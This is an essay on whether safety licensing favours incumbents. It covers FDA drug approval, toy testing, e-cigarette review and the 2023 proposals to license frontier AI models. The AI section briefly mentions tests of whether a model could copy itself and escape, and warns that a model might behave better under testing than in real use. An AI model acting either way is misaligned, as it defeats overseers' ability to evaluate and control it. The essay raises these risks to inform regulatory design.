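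Carpenter asked whether larger and older companies would have an advantage even if all companies had equal political influence and made equally good products. He built a mathematical model of a regulator that wants to protect its reputation for safety. In this model, approval is hard to reverse because withdrawing a harmful drug does not restore the regulator's reputation. The regulator therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence, but patients and companies press it to decide.

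At the start, the regulator has only a rough idea of how dangerous the drug is. Call the variance of this first estimate s, and let σ² measure how much chance affects the trial results. After t years of trials, the remaining uncertainty is

S = 1/(1/s + t/σ²).

Each additional month of trials reduces S by less than the month before. The regulator approves the drug when its estimate of the danger falls to a threshold, which becomes less strict as S shrinks.

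A familiar company has an advantage because the regulator already knows how careful it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that σ² is 1 and that the starting variance is 2 for an unknown company but 1.2 for a familiar one. To simplify the model, suppose that both drugs look equally safe and that the regulator approves each as soon as S reaches 0.5. The unknown company then waits 18 months and the familiar company 14, even though the familiar company's drug is no safer and the regulator is not showing favouritism. Carpenter shows that a familiar company with a somewhat poor safety record can even get faster approval than an unknown one, because the regulator is less uncertain about it.

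The second advantage goes to the first companies to treat a disease. In the model, political pressure for approval comes from patients who would benefit from the new drug and have no existing drug for their condition. This pressure is stronger when the patients are well organised, as people with AIDS were in the 1980s and early 1990s.

If a disease has 100,000 patients and the first drug would help 60 percent of them, 60,000 people have a strong reason to demand its approval. A later drug that would help 70 percent could help only 28,000 of the 40,000 patients who still lack a treatment. Fewer people press for the later drug even though it is better, so the regulator takes longer to review it. Large companies often benefit from the faster approval of first drugs because they can afford to enter new fields early, as Burroughs Wellcome did with the AIDS drug AZT.

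Delay is also harder on small companies. A start-up may lose its investors while it waits for approval, whereas an established company has other products to sell.

Carpenter's model shows why Stigler's method of inferring a policy's purpose from its effects can go wrong, since a captured regulator and a neutral one may both approve large companies' drugs faster. The model doesn't prove that familiarity explains Olson's results, and it omits important factors, such as companies' decisions to develop fewer drugs when the regulator becomes stricter. But inferring capture now requires evidence that would distinguish it from familiarity. One could compare companies that have equal experience with the FDA but unequal political influence. If the more influential companies got faster approvals for similar drugs, familiarity could not explain the difference.

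Carpenter also notes that both explanations can be true. A large company might have political influence and also benefit from familiarity. Newcomers are at a disadvantage in either case, but the remedy differs. If reviewers are slow because they know little about a new company, giving them better information about it earlier would help, but this would not reduce political influence.

### Pressure to approve and pressure to refuse

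Corrosive capture would mean that drug companies had persuaded the FDA to accept weaker evidence or to overlook dangers. When Senator Edward Kennedy asked the consumer advocate Ralph Nader whether the industry and consumer groups pressed the agency equally hard, Nader answered that the industry's pressure was 1,000 times greater.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, saw the opposite problem. Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that the agency had not tried to count them, but he could not find one about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman explains that approvals are easy to criticise because almost every drug injures somebody and almost every application contains evidence that falls short of the strictest standard. A critic who ignores the benefits can therefore make nearly any approval look foolish. Patients who died waiting for a drug are much harder to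 identify than those it injured.

Organised patients later put some pressure on the FDA in the other direction. The agency sped up its decisions on AIDS drugs in response, and Olson wrote in 1995 that it seemed to fear complaints from consumers more than those from the industry. Faster approval, or approval on less evidence, therefore does not by itself show that companies have captured the FDA, since patients with a fatal disease may sincerely want to take a greater risk.

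Companies have a more direct opportunity for influence through the fees the FDA charges them, which help pay for the reviews of their own products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) acknowledges that the fees provide adequate resources, but argues that the FDA's power is significantly weakened because it must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay them. It also calls the movement of staff between the FDA and the industry an "endemic challenge".

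Fees let the FDA employ its own reviewers and avoid the kind of staff shortage that the FAA had when it supervised Boeing. A company's interest in a quick answer is also partly the public's interest, because delay hurts patients when the drug is good. The danger is that officials avoid offending a future employer, or start to see the companies as customers, which would be cultural capture in Kwak's sense. But fees and job changes show only how companies could influence the agency, which doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

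Companies also depend on the FDA. Carpenter observes in his 2024 essay that a drug company usually makes more profit from its newest products than from its older ones, partly because of patents. It will need the agency's approval again and again, so it has a strong reason to keep the reviewers' trust. This helps the FDA most before a drug reaches the market. The AI Now Institute finds that the agency is much less able to act once doctors are prescribing the drug.

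Since the 1970s the FDA has also asked committees of outside experts for advice. The committees bring in knowledge that the agency may lack and make it harder for a company to succeed by influencing one official. In Seidman's account, an FDA official said the agency was also looking for a way to spread responsibility for its decisions.

### Patents, generic drugs and objections from rivals

The approval process has none of the main features of an entry licence, but Congress has attached some economic protection to it. A patent can stop other companies from copying a new drug. Federal law also gives some newly approved drugs a period of market exclusivity, during which the FDA cannot approve certain competing versions even if they are safe and effective. These protections are meant to reward companies for research and testing. Unlike a trucking certificate, they expire, and they do not normally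 stop a competitor from developing a different drug for the same disease.

Rivals can oppose an application only on limited grounds. Anyone may send the FDA a citizen petition, and brand-name companies have used these petitions to try to delay cheaper generic copies of their drugs. The company has to give a scientific or legal reason, for example that the copy does not work in the same way. It cannot simply argue that it already supplies the market, as an airline could when it opposed a rival's application to the CAB.

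A weak petition may still be profitable if the FDA delays its decision while it considers the argument. Suppose a brand-name drug earns an extra $2 million a day without generic competition. A 90-day delay is then worth $180 million, far more than it costs to write a petition. Some petitions raise real safety problems, so the FDA cannot ignore them all.

| Question | Drug approval |
|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need? | No, but it must prove that the drug is effective as well as safe |
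| Does the regulator limit the number of approvals? | No, though exclusivity can block certain competing versions for a time |
| May rivals oppose an application? | Yes, by petition on scientific or legal grounds, but not because they already serve the market |
| Does the regulator control prices or output? | No |
| How heavy is the fixed cost for a small firm? | Very heavy, because of the trials and the high rate of failure |
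| Who makes the technical judgement, and who pays them? | FDA staff, with outside advisers; companies pay for the trials and help to fund the reviews through fees |

The cost of approval also affects competition from generic drugs, which copy existing products. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports that significantly more manufacturers entered and consumer prices fell after Congress renewed the generic-drug fee law in 2017 and regulatory barriers came down. Easier entry for generics reduces the reward for inventing new drugs, but the paper estimates that consumers gained more from the added competition than they lost from reduced innovation. These findings support the argument that a government can sometimes reduce the cost of certification without giving up the safety review. They also make it hard to treat company fees simply as a sign of capture, since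 competition increased after the law renewed them.

The FDA has occasionally come close to asking whether the market needs another drug. At the 1973 hearings, its officials defended the absence of some foreign drugs by saying that Americans already had adequate alternatives. But the heart drug oxprenolol, which was then available in Britain and not in the United States, could help some people with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate the American substitute.

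FDA staff also told Seidman about an official who could block heart drugs, distrusted the drug companies and thought enough drugs were already on the market. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. The official's view resembled the CAB's attitude to new airlines, but the law did not require new drugs to meet a test of public need, and no established company had to ask him for protection. The FDA's managers eventually recognised the delay and began to remove the bottlenecks. By September 1974 Wardell, a leading critic of the FDA, was telling Congress that the agency had improved markedly.

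## Toy testing and tobacco review

Critics say two American safety laws, one for children's products and one for tobacco, protected the largest company in each industry. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008, after several dozen companies, including the toy maker Mattel, recalled products over safety problems such as lead. In 2009 it passed the Tobacco Control Act, which Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, supported and Altria's main rivals opposed. Both laws made it expensive for small firms to sell new products, though neither limits the number of firms.

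### The price of a toy test

The 2008 law set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that make plastic softer. Companies that make products for children aged 12 and under must send samples to an accredited outside laboratory for testing and then certify that the products comply. They must repeat the tests periodically and whenever they make a material change to a product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces the law but does not approve each toy before it goes on sale.

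A laboratory charges for each design it tests, however many copies the maker sells. The CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, a staff review from 2021, gives the example of a $200 annual test for a toy that sells for $25. The maker has to sell 800 toys a year to bring the cost down to 1 percent of revenue:

200 / (25 × 800) = 0.01.

The staff consider a cost above 1 percent of revenue potentially significant. A company that sells 80 of these toys pays 10 percent of its revenue for the same test, while one that sells 80,000 pays 0.01 percent.

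Many tests cost far more than $200. A maker of wooden toys told the CPSC that testing a low-volume product had cost $2,000, equal to the revenue from 80 toys sold at $25 each. The company reduced this to $200 or less by testing components shared by several products, which the CPSC allows. It still dropped many low-volume products, "not for safety reasons but for testing costs". An importer decided not to sell a handmade German doll in the United States because the tests would cost $2,350. Several crib suppliers said that small makers of custom cribs had left the market.

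These examples come from a few companies, and the CPSC did not count how many firms or products had disappeared. But its staff agreed that the cost remained significant for many small businesses.

### Mattel's own laboratories

Mattel's six recalls in 2007 involved more than 2 million toys. In June 2009, the company agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for violating the ban on lead paint, and weeks later the CPSC allowed it to do its own testing.

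The 2008 law lets a manufacturer's laboratory count as an outside laboratory if it is "firewalled", meaning protected from pressure by its owner. Ewell (2009), in *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies*, sets out the conditions:

1. The Commission must find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one.
2. The laboratory must have procedures to protect its results from undue influence.
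3. It must notify the Commission immediately if anyone tries to hide or influence results.
4. People must be able to report such attempts to the Commission confidentially.

The laboratory also needs the same international accreditation as an independent one. Four senior CPSC officials examined training records, manuals and organisation charts, and unanimously recommended approving seven Mattel laboratories in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California. They rejected Mattel's requests to test metal jewellery for lead at one of the Mexican laboratories and to run small-parts tests at the Californian one. The commissioners voted 3–0 to approve the laboratories and issued no press release, according to Claims Journal (2009).

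An environmental campaigner, Michael Green, complained that Mattel had gained an advantage over smaller companies, which still had to pay independent laboratories. Don Mays of Consumers Union compared the arrangement to "the fox guarding the henhouse" in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Mattel answered that it could test more toys because its staff worked close to the production lines, and that it still sent some toys to outside laboratories.

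The arrangement resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, since in both cases the company's own employees make the safety finding. The risk is probably smaller for toys, because a second laboratory can repeat a test for lead against a fixed limit, while a judgement about a new flight-control system is much harder to check.

Mattel lobbied hard for the firewall clause. Reason's *Plastic Politics* claims that the company spent $1 million on that effort. Claims Journal cites federal records showing that Mattel spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008, but the article does not tie the whole sum to this clause. The lobbying shows that Mattel wanted easier terms for itself, but not that it wanted Congress to impose tests on its competitors, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would suggest. The recalls are enough to explain the testing requirement.

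Other companies could use the clause too, and two of the 11 firewalled laboratories the CPSC had accepted by 2010 belonged to companies other than Mattel. But the clause helped only companies that could afford an accredited laboratory, which someone making 80 wooden toys a year could not.

### Relief for small makers

The CPSC began to reduce the cost of testing in 2009, when it decided that wood, most fabrics and some other materials did not need lead tests. Congress went further in August 2011 with *Public Law 112-28* (2011), which required the CPSC to find alternative tests for small-batch manufacturers, or to exempt them from outside testing if no alternative was practicable.

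A company qualifies if its annual revenue from consumer products is no more than $1 million, a limit that rises with inflation. The relief covers a product only if the company made no more than 7,500 units of it in the previous year. Companies of any size must still get some outside tests, including those for pacifiers, small parts in toys for children under three, and durable infant products such as cribs. Companies exempt from testing must still meet the lead limit.

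About 2,300 businesses registered for this relief in 2019. Many others have revenue slightly too high to qualify, although the government classes them as small for other purposes. Some AI bills also use size thresholds, which can leave a company just above the cutoff with the full cost of compliance.

The case for the law is strong. Lead can cause irreversible brain damage, parents cannot see it in paint, and a toy from a small workshop can be as dangerous as one from Mattel. CPSC commissioner Robert Adler pointed out that in 2011 Congress had refused to halt or severely weaken outside testing despite many calls to do so. But the relief for small makers came three years after the law, and the CPSC does not know how many of them had given up by then.

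### Old cigarettes and new products

Under the Tobacco Control Act, a product that was on the American market on February 15, 2007 can stay there without FDA review. If the manufacturer modifies it in any way, it becomes a new product and needs authorisation. According to the FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders*, a company can avoid a full application by showing that a new product is "substantially equivalent" to an eligible older one. This helps a company that already sells cigarettes introduce a similar one, but it is much less useful for e-cigarettes, which mostly reached the market after 2007. The FDA began regulating e-cigarettes in 2016, and companies already selling them had to apply for authorisation by September 9, 2020.

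As a result, most ordinary cigarettes needed no review, while e-cigarettes, which the FDA considers less harmful for smokers who switch completely, had to pass a demanding one. Altria had an interest in protecting existing cigarettes from new competitors, but its support for the law does not show that it wrote this rule or that Congress adopted the rule to please it. Health groups also supported the law, and reviewing every cigarette already on sale would have been a huge task. Few Americans used e-cigarettes in 2009, so Congress probably did not choose the date to keep them out. Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence that Altria had shaped the rule, such as drafts or letters.

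### A test of effects on the whole population

The FDA judges a tobacco product by whether allowing it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", considering risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who do not use tobacco. It cannot apply the safety and effectiveness standard it uses for medicines. For e-cigarettes, the main question is whether the benefit to smokers who switch outweighs the harm to young people who start.

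Suppose that a tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette would lead 1,000 smokers to switch and 100 young people to start, while a mango version would lead 1,100 smokers to switch and 600 young people to start. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each smoker who switches gains as much as each young person who starts loses. The mango version then has a net benefit of 1,100 − 600 = 500, so it is better than no e-cigarette at all. But it is 400 worse than the tobacco-flavoured version, which has a net benefit of 900, because it helps 100 more smokers and harms 500 more young people.

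The FDA made this kind of comparison when it required makers of flavoured e-cigarettes to show that their products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. The mango product might pass if no tobacco-flavoured alternative existed, so approval depends partly on what smokers can already buy. The test resembles public convenience and necessity in this respect, but the FDA does not protect existing suppliers. A second tobacco-flavoured brand can pass even if the first could supply every customer, and the FDA does not count the first company's lost sales against the second brand.

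### Millions of applications and 39 authorisations

By September 30, 2025, companies had applied to sell about 26.6 million e-cigarette products, according to the yearly figures in the FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics*.

| Result | E-cigarette products |
|---|---|
| Refused at the first check, for example because the application was incomplete | 19.75 million |
| Refused for lacking enough information for scientific review | 5.17 million |
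| Denied authorisation | 1.49 million |
| Authorised | 39 |

These numbers make success look harder for a serious applicant than it was. One company applied for more than 17 million products, and a maker that sells many flavours at several strengths can file a huge number of weak applications.

Which companies succeeded is more informative. According to Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*, the 39 products authorised by January 2026 included some from Juul, NJOY, Vuse and Logic. R.J. Reynolds owns Vuse, and Altria bought NJOY in 2023, after the FDA had authorised NJOY's first products. The FDA also refused applications from established companies, including those for several Vuse menthol products and, in 2022, Juul's whole system. It authorised parts of the Juul system in July 2025.

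This looks more like the effect of high fixed costs than of favouritism. An applicant needs evidence about smokers who switch and young people who start, and a shop that mixes its own liquids can hardly pay for such studies on every flavour. Small makers challenged the FDA's application rule, partly because they thought the agency had not considered cheaper alternatives. They lost in February 2026 because the Tobacco Control Act itself imposes key requirements that the FDA cannot waive (Tobacco Reporter, *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule*, 2026). Congress would have to provide any relief like the 2011 toy law.

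The rules have not kept unauthorised products off the shelves. Most e-cigarettes on sale in the United States are illegal, and nearly all of the illegal ones are flavoured and disposable. This hurts companies that obey the law, including large ones. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that subsidiaries of Altria and Reynolds are now trying to overturn the authorisation rule. They complain that reviews delay their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market. If the rule was meant to protect these companies, they are no longer satisfied with the protection, but this is little evidence of what Altria expected in 2009.

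Youth tobacco use is also a good public-health reason for strict review. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA* (2026) cites a 2025 survey showing that more than 2 million middle and high school students used tobacco products. E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches were the most common, and about 90 percent of the students who used them chose flavoured ones.

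### Disputes over what the standard requires

The standard "appropriate for the protection of the public health" doesn't specify what evidence a company needs, and rejected applicants accused the FDA of changing its requirements. HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit Flavored Vapes for Adults* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the agency in April 2025. FDA Law Blog reports that the Court called the standard "inherently comparative", which supported comparisons between flavours.

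The dispute continued after the ruling. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited it when upholding the denial of a menthol e-cigarette, and held that the FDA had not needed to consult the public on a formal rule. On August 10 the Ninth Circuit upheld the denial of another company's fruit and candy flavours. But on August 19 the Fifth Circuit overturned denials for several other manufacturers. Law.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026) explains that the judges now considered the required comparison with tobacco flavours a general rule, which the FDA should have opened to public comment first.

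The FDA had relaxed the comparison in May 2026, when it authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by Glas. Users must prove their age with government identification and keep the device near a paired phone, and an app occasionally checks who is using it. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes a memo in which the FDA acknowledged that Glas's mango and blueberry flavours had no statistically significant advantage over tobacco flavour for adult smokers. Juul and NJOY had shown such an advantage for menthol. The FDA excused Glas from showing one because it thought young people were unlikely to use the locked device.

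This reasoning is consistent with the population test. In the earlier example, if a lock reduced the number of young people who start on mango from 600 to 100, the mango flavour's net benefit would rise from 500 to 1,000, more than that of the tobacco flavour. But the Associated Press (2026) notes that Donald Trump had promised as a candidate to "save" vaping and won support from e-cigarette companies. It is reasonable to suspect corrosive capture, though proving it would require evidence that political pressure, rather than the locking technology, changed the FDA's decision.

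By August 2026 the FDA had authorised 48 e-cigarette products, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) describes an FDA policy, issued on May 8, of giving low enforcement priority to many unauthorised products whose applications have passed the first two checks. The products remain illegal, and health groups sued in July to stop the policy. While it lasts, a company may be able to earn money from a product during the review, so it may apply even if it expects a refusal. Among newcomers, this helps only those that can afford a complete application.

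### How the two laws affected entry

| Question | Toy testing | Tobacco review |
|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need? | No | No, but the benefit may depend on what smokers can already buy |
| Does the regulator limit the number of products or firms? | No | No |
| May rivals oppose an application? | No, because toys need no individual approval | Not on the ground that they already serve the market |
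| Does the regulator control prices or output? | No | No, though it can restrict marketing |
| How heavy is the fixed cost for a small firm? | Heavy for small batches, with some relief since 2011 | Very heavy for a firm with many flavours |
| Who makes the technical judgement, and who pays them? | A laboratory that the maker pays or, with permission, owns | FDA staff, using evidence that the applicant pays for |

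Under both laws, companies bear costs for each product, which discourages variety as well as small firms. A company that sells 80,000 copies of one toy needs one set of tests, while a company that sells 80 copies each of 1,000 toys needs 1,000 sets. Letting companies test shared components once removes much of this difference.

Both laws also gave established companies or products easier terms. The tobacco rule is harder for a newcomer to overcome because it depends on a product having been on sale in 2007, whereas a growing toy company could eventually build its own laboratory. The tobacco rule resembles the clauses that gave existing airlines and truckers easier access to certificates in the 1930s, except that it protects products instead of firms.

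When a standard is vague, a company may pay for tests without knowing what result would pass. Toy makers mostly avoid this risk because the lead limit is a number, so they can choose materials that meet it before paying for the official test. An e-cigarette company may spend heavily on studies before learning that the FDA wanted a different comparison. Juul survived a refusal and waited three years for authorisation, but a small company with no other product might have closed by then.

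## The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI

In May 2023 the chief executive of OpenAI and the president of Microsoft both called on the American government to license the most capable AI models, including their own companies' models. Two senators published a licensing framework that September, and a group of researchers set out the arguments in more detail. They all proposed a form of safety certification, with conditions about testing, security and reporting rather than whether the market needed another supplier. But some wanted to license a model's development as well as its release. A regulator that judges a company before its product exists has little to test and therefore more discretion.

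### What each proposal would have licensed

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16. He suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Companies would test these models internally and externally before release and publish the results. The article *OpenAI CEO embraces government regulation in Senate hearing* quotes him as saying the requirements should cover both "development and release". In answer to a senator, he also proposed audits by experts independent of both the company and the regulator, and specific tests that a model would have to pass, such as whether it could copy itself and escape. Several senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

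Microsoft wanted to license models and also the data centres used to train and run powerful ones, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft's blueprint, *Governing AI*, describes a narrower requirement for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids. These systems would have to run in licensed facilities, where the operator could intervene if the application's own safeguards failed. A grid operator could build such a facility and qualify for the licence itself, so the licence would not be reserved for large cloud companies.

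Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared licensing a powerful model to reviewing the safety of an aeroplane, bus or car, according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. CyberScoop (2023) reports that he wanted AI specialists inside government agencies to evaluate products, and that he and Altman both favoured a new independent agency. In July, Microsoft (2023) made a voluntary commitment to support licensing the "secure development and deployment" of highly capable models.

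Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their framework in September. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported it and described a licensing system under an independent oversight body, covering AI models and uses according to their risk. *Certified Safe* (2024), a later proposal for an AI approval system, quotes the main conditions. Developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents, and the oversight body could audit applicants. These conditions concern how a company is run more than whether its model is safe. They require a testing programme but do not set a test result that would stop a release.

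In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave a much fuller account in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted governments to begin by developing safety standards and requiring companies to disclose information. They considered licensing a further option for models that might cause large-scale harm, if fines and other penalties seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risks justified.

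They also separated a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. For the deployment licence, the developer would have to show that the finished model met safety standards, much as a drug company does. It would assess whether the model had dangerous capabilities and whether it reliably did what people intended, and outside experts would check the work. The result would decide the terms of release:

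- A model with no severe risk would need no special restrictions.
- If the risk was uncertain, the developer might limit who could obtain the model and monitor it for perhaps 12 months.
- A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards, such as checks on customers.
- The developer could not deploy a model whose severe risks it could not control.

The table puts the four proposals to the same questions as the earlier cases. "Not mentioned" refers to the licensing terms described above.

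| Question | Altman | Microsoft | Blumenthal and Hawley | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need? | No, only safety | No, only safety | No, only good safety practices | No, only safety and security |
| Does the regulator limit the number of licences? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| May rivals oppose an application? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
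| Does the regulator control prices or output? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not prices, but possibly the size of new models |
| How heavy is the fixed cost for a small firm? | None below the threshold | Falls on data centres as well as models | Four permanent programmes and possible audits | Possibly heavy, with subsidies suggested |
| Who makes the technical judgement? | An agency, with independent auditors | Specialists in government agencies | An independent oversight body | Developers and outside experts, under a regulator |

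An American agency can normally refuse a licence only on grounds that its statute allows, so Congress had to write the test of public convenience and necessity into the airline and trucking laws. A statute based only on these four proposals would not have let officials refuse a safe model on the ground that the market already had enough, although Congress could have added a test of need when drafting it.

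Anderljung and colleagues came closest to proposing a control on output. They expected that standards for the most capable models might forbid large jumps in capability, perhaps by capping training computation at a set multiple of the amount used for the largest model already known to be safe. If the multiple were three and that model had used 10^25 operations, nobody could train a model with more than 3 × 10^25. This safety rule would limit the size of each model, not the number of suppliers, but it could still prevent a newcomer from overtaking the leaders in one step.

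### The licence to develop

The main argument for requiring permission before training is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Someone can steal its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies also use new models internally, including some they may never offer to the public. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week other people had posted them on several websites. A licence required only for wide release might have come too late to prevent this.

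Under the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, a developer might need strong security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cite two American precedents. The owner of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

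Before training, the regulator has no model to examine, whereas inspectors in the two precedents can examine the aircraft or identify the germ. It has to judge the company's security, procedures and forecast of what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the activity or the company. A company licence would resemble the fitness test for trucking firms. Requiring a start-up to have a large security team before it has raised the money to train its first model would be like requiring a carrier to own its trucks before it applied.

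An early review could also help a newcomer avoid spending money on a model that the regulator might later reject. Suppose training costs $100 million, the final tests cost $20 million, an approved model is worth $300 million, and half of all models pass. If only a deployment licence is required, a company spends $120 million for an expected return of $150 million, an expected gain of $30 million.

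Now add a review before training that costs $5 million. If it stops exactly the projects that would fail later, the company's expected gain rises to

0.5 × (300 − 120) − 5 = $85 million.

If it stops half of all projects for reasons that have nothing to do with whether they would pass, the gain falls to

0.5 × (150 − 120) − 5 = $10 million.

The effect on newcomers therefore depends on how well the early review predicts the final one. In 2023 nobody could reliably predict which models would be dangerous, so a licence to develop would have left much to officials' judgement. An established developer could support its forecasts with records of earlier models, while a new company could offer only a plan. Even a neutral regulator might then favour the established company, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval.

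### Whether the companies wanted protection

OpenAI and Microsoft had a stake in the design of the licence. According to GeekWire, Altman said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 specialised chips exclusively for the company. Both companies could afford a costly approval process. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists 24 authors, seven of them affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although it states that this does not imply their employers' endorsement.

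When Microsoft published its blueprint, Fortune reported fears of regulatory capture, with large corporations shaping the rules. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) records that libertarian writers, including Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quickly opposed an AI licence. Much of their argument was that governments could rely on self-regulation, intellectual property law, duties of care and lawsuits instead. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries already combine approval regulation with such arrangements, so the usefulness of one does not rule out another.

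Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warned that licensing could "concentrate development amongst large organizations" and make it harder for smaller ones to compete. *Certified Safe*, which quotes them, gives three ways this could happen. Large firms might lobby for rules that hurt smaller competitors, experienced firms might get faster decisions, and small firms might be unable to pay for the process.

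The history of airline and trucking regulation only weakly supports the charge of capture, because those regulators could reject a competent firm to protect existing ones. The history of drug and toy regulation supports the cost argument, which doesn't depend on that power.

Altman's proposed threshold would have exempted small models, which OpenAI would have had reason to include if it had wanted to burden every small competitor. The licence would have most affected companies about to train their first very large model. If approval cost $20 million, it would add 20 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, while a company that trained only small models would pay nothing. Such a licence could protect the leaders from their closest challengers without affecting most AI start-ups.

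By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is evidence of interest and lobbying, but the proposals did not produce a law that shifted policy toward the companies. The companies' statements also do not show that they wanted to exclude rivals. The companies may have both feared the technology and expected to profit from the rules.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation could increase the power of established companies and wanted governments to resist this. They suggested subsidies to reduce compliance costs for smaller organisations, waiting periods before officials could work for the companies they had regulated, and powers to stop abuses of market dominance. They also thought officials should rotate between jobs, and that academics and civil society should help write the rules.

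These measures are useful, but some conflict with the regulator's need for expertise. Anderljung and colleagues say that companies often hold the knowledge needed for regulation, and that officials without it are easier to capture. A long waiting period reduces the influence of future employers, but may also discourage specialists from joining the government. Subsidies address the cost of tests better than they address the regulator's discretion, because money doesn't help a company that cannot tell what would satisfy the regulator.

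### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's method would suit frontier AI, mainly for reasons unrelated to capture. The method works because officials can identify the product and its maker, observe the tests and anticipate most of what might go wrong. They find that AI meets these conditions poorly, though they think this could change.

The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients applies to the same product. But other companies can retrain an AI model slightly (fine-tuning) or connect it to tools that let it do more, and either change can make it more dangerous. If every change required approval, the regulator would have to review a huge number of versions, but if few did, a dangerous version might escape review. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, which added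 a dangerous new system to an already approved design.

This also makes it unclear who should apply for a license. The company that sells a product may not have built the model inside it. The seller decides which safeguards to use but may not know enough about the model to test it properly. The original developer knows more about the model but cannot foresee everything customers will do with it.

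A deeper problem is uncertainty about the harm. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and a large trial can show how often it happens. With AI, officials may be able to name a possible harm but have no basis for giving it a probability, a situation the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. They may also fail to foresee other harms.

Developers often use "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell point out that testers mostly look for failures they have already thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also learn to behave better during tests than in actual use. Even if a model passes every test, officials may therefore lack the kind of evidence that a successful drug trial provides.

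The risk from an AI model can also begin earlier than the risk from a drug. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would try to steal it. An unreleased AI model could be valuable to a thief, so the regulator might have to approve large training runs or the data centres that store the models. This supports requiring a licence to develop models, but it extends the regulator's control to the stage when the evidence is weakest.

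Enforcement would require officials to know who is training a model and to see all the tests. The computing power needed for frontier models could help officials detect large projects, but developers share little information about their models, and some projects might move abroad. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to complete the studies they promise to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

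Carpenter and Ezell suspect, but have no proof, that approval regulation works better in an industry with few companies, because officials can watch them more easily. If they are right, supervision conflicts with competition, and a regulator might prefer a small industry for its own convenience, even if no company had asked it to keep others out. Newcomers could then suffer much as they would under capture, although this would not be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

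Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, while researchers improve their tests. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. They acknowledge that this gradual approach has a serious problem because society may not be able to recover from the worst mistakes.

### An approval scheme based on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* proposes a detailed procedure for approving AI, adapted mainly from the FAA's certification of new aircraft designs. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from a 2023 executive order. An imaginary agency, the Federal AI Administration, would run the process:

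1. The developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Most projects below the threshold go no further.
2. It applies for a Training Authorization. The application describes the model, predicts its capabilities at several points during training, and sets out the safety measures and the security of the data centre.
3. The developer tests intermediate versions during training. If the model becomes much more capable than predicted, the agency can demand better security or stop the training.
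4. Meanwhile the agency draws up a Certification Basis, meaning a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans tests for each one.
5. After training, the developer carries out the tests and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency issues a certificate that states how the developer may deploy it.
6. The developer continues to monitor the model and maintain its safeguards after release.

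This makes the licence to develop less arbitrary. The developer must commit to predictions, which both sides can compare with the results during training. But a company that has trained many models will probably make better predictions than a new one, and wrong predictions can lead to delays.

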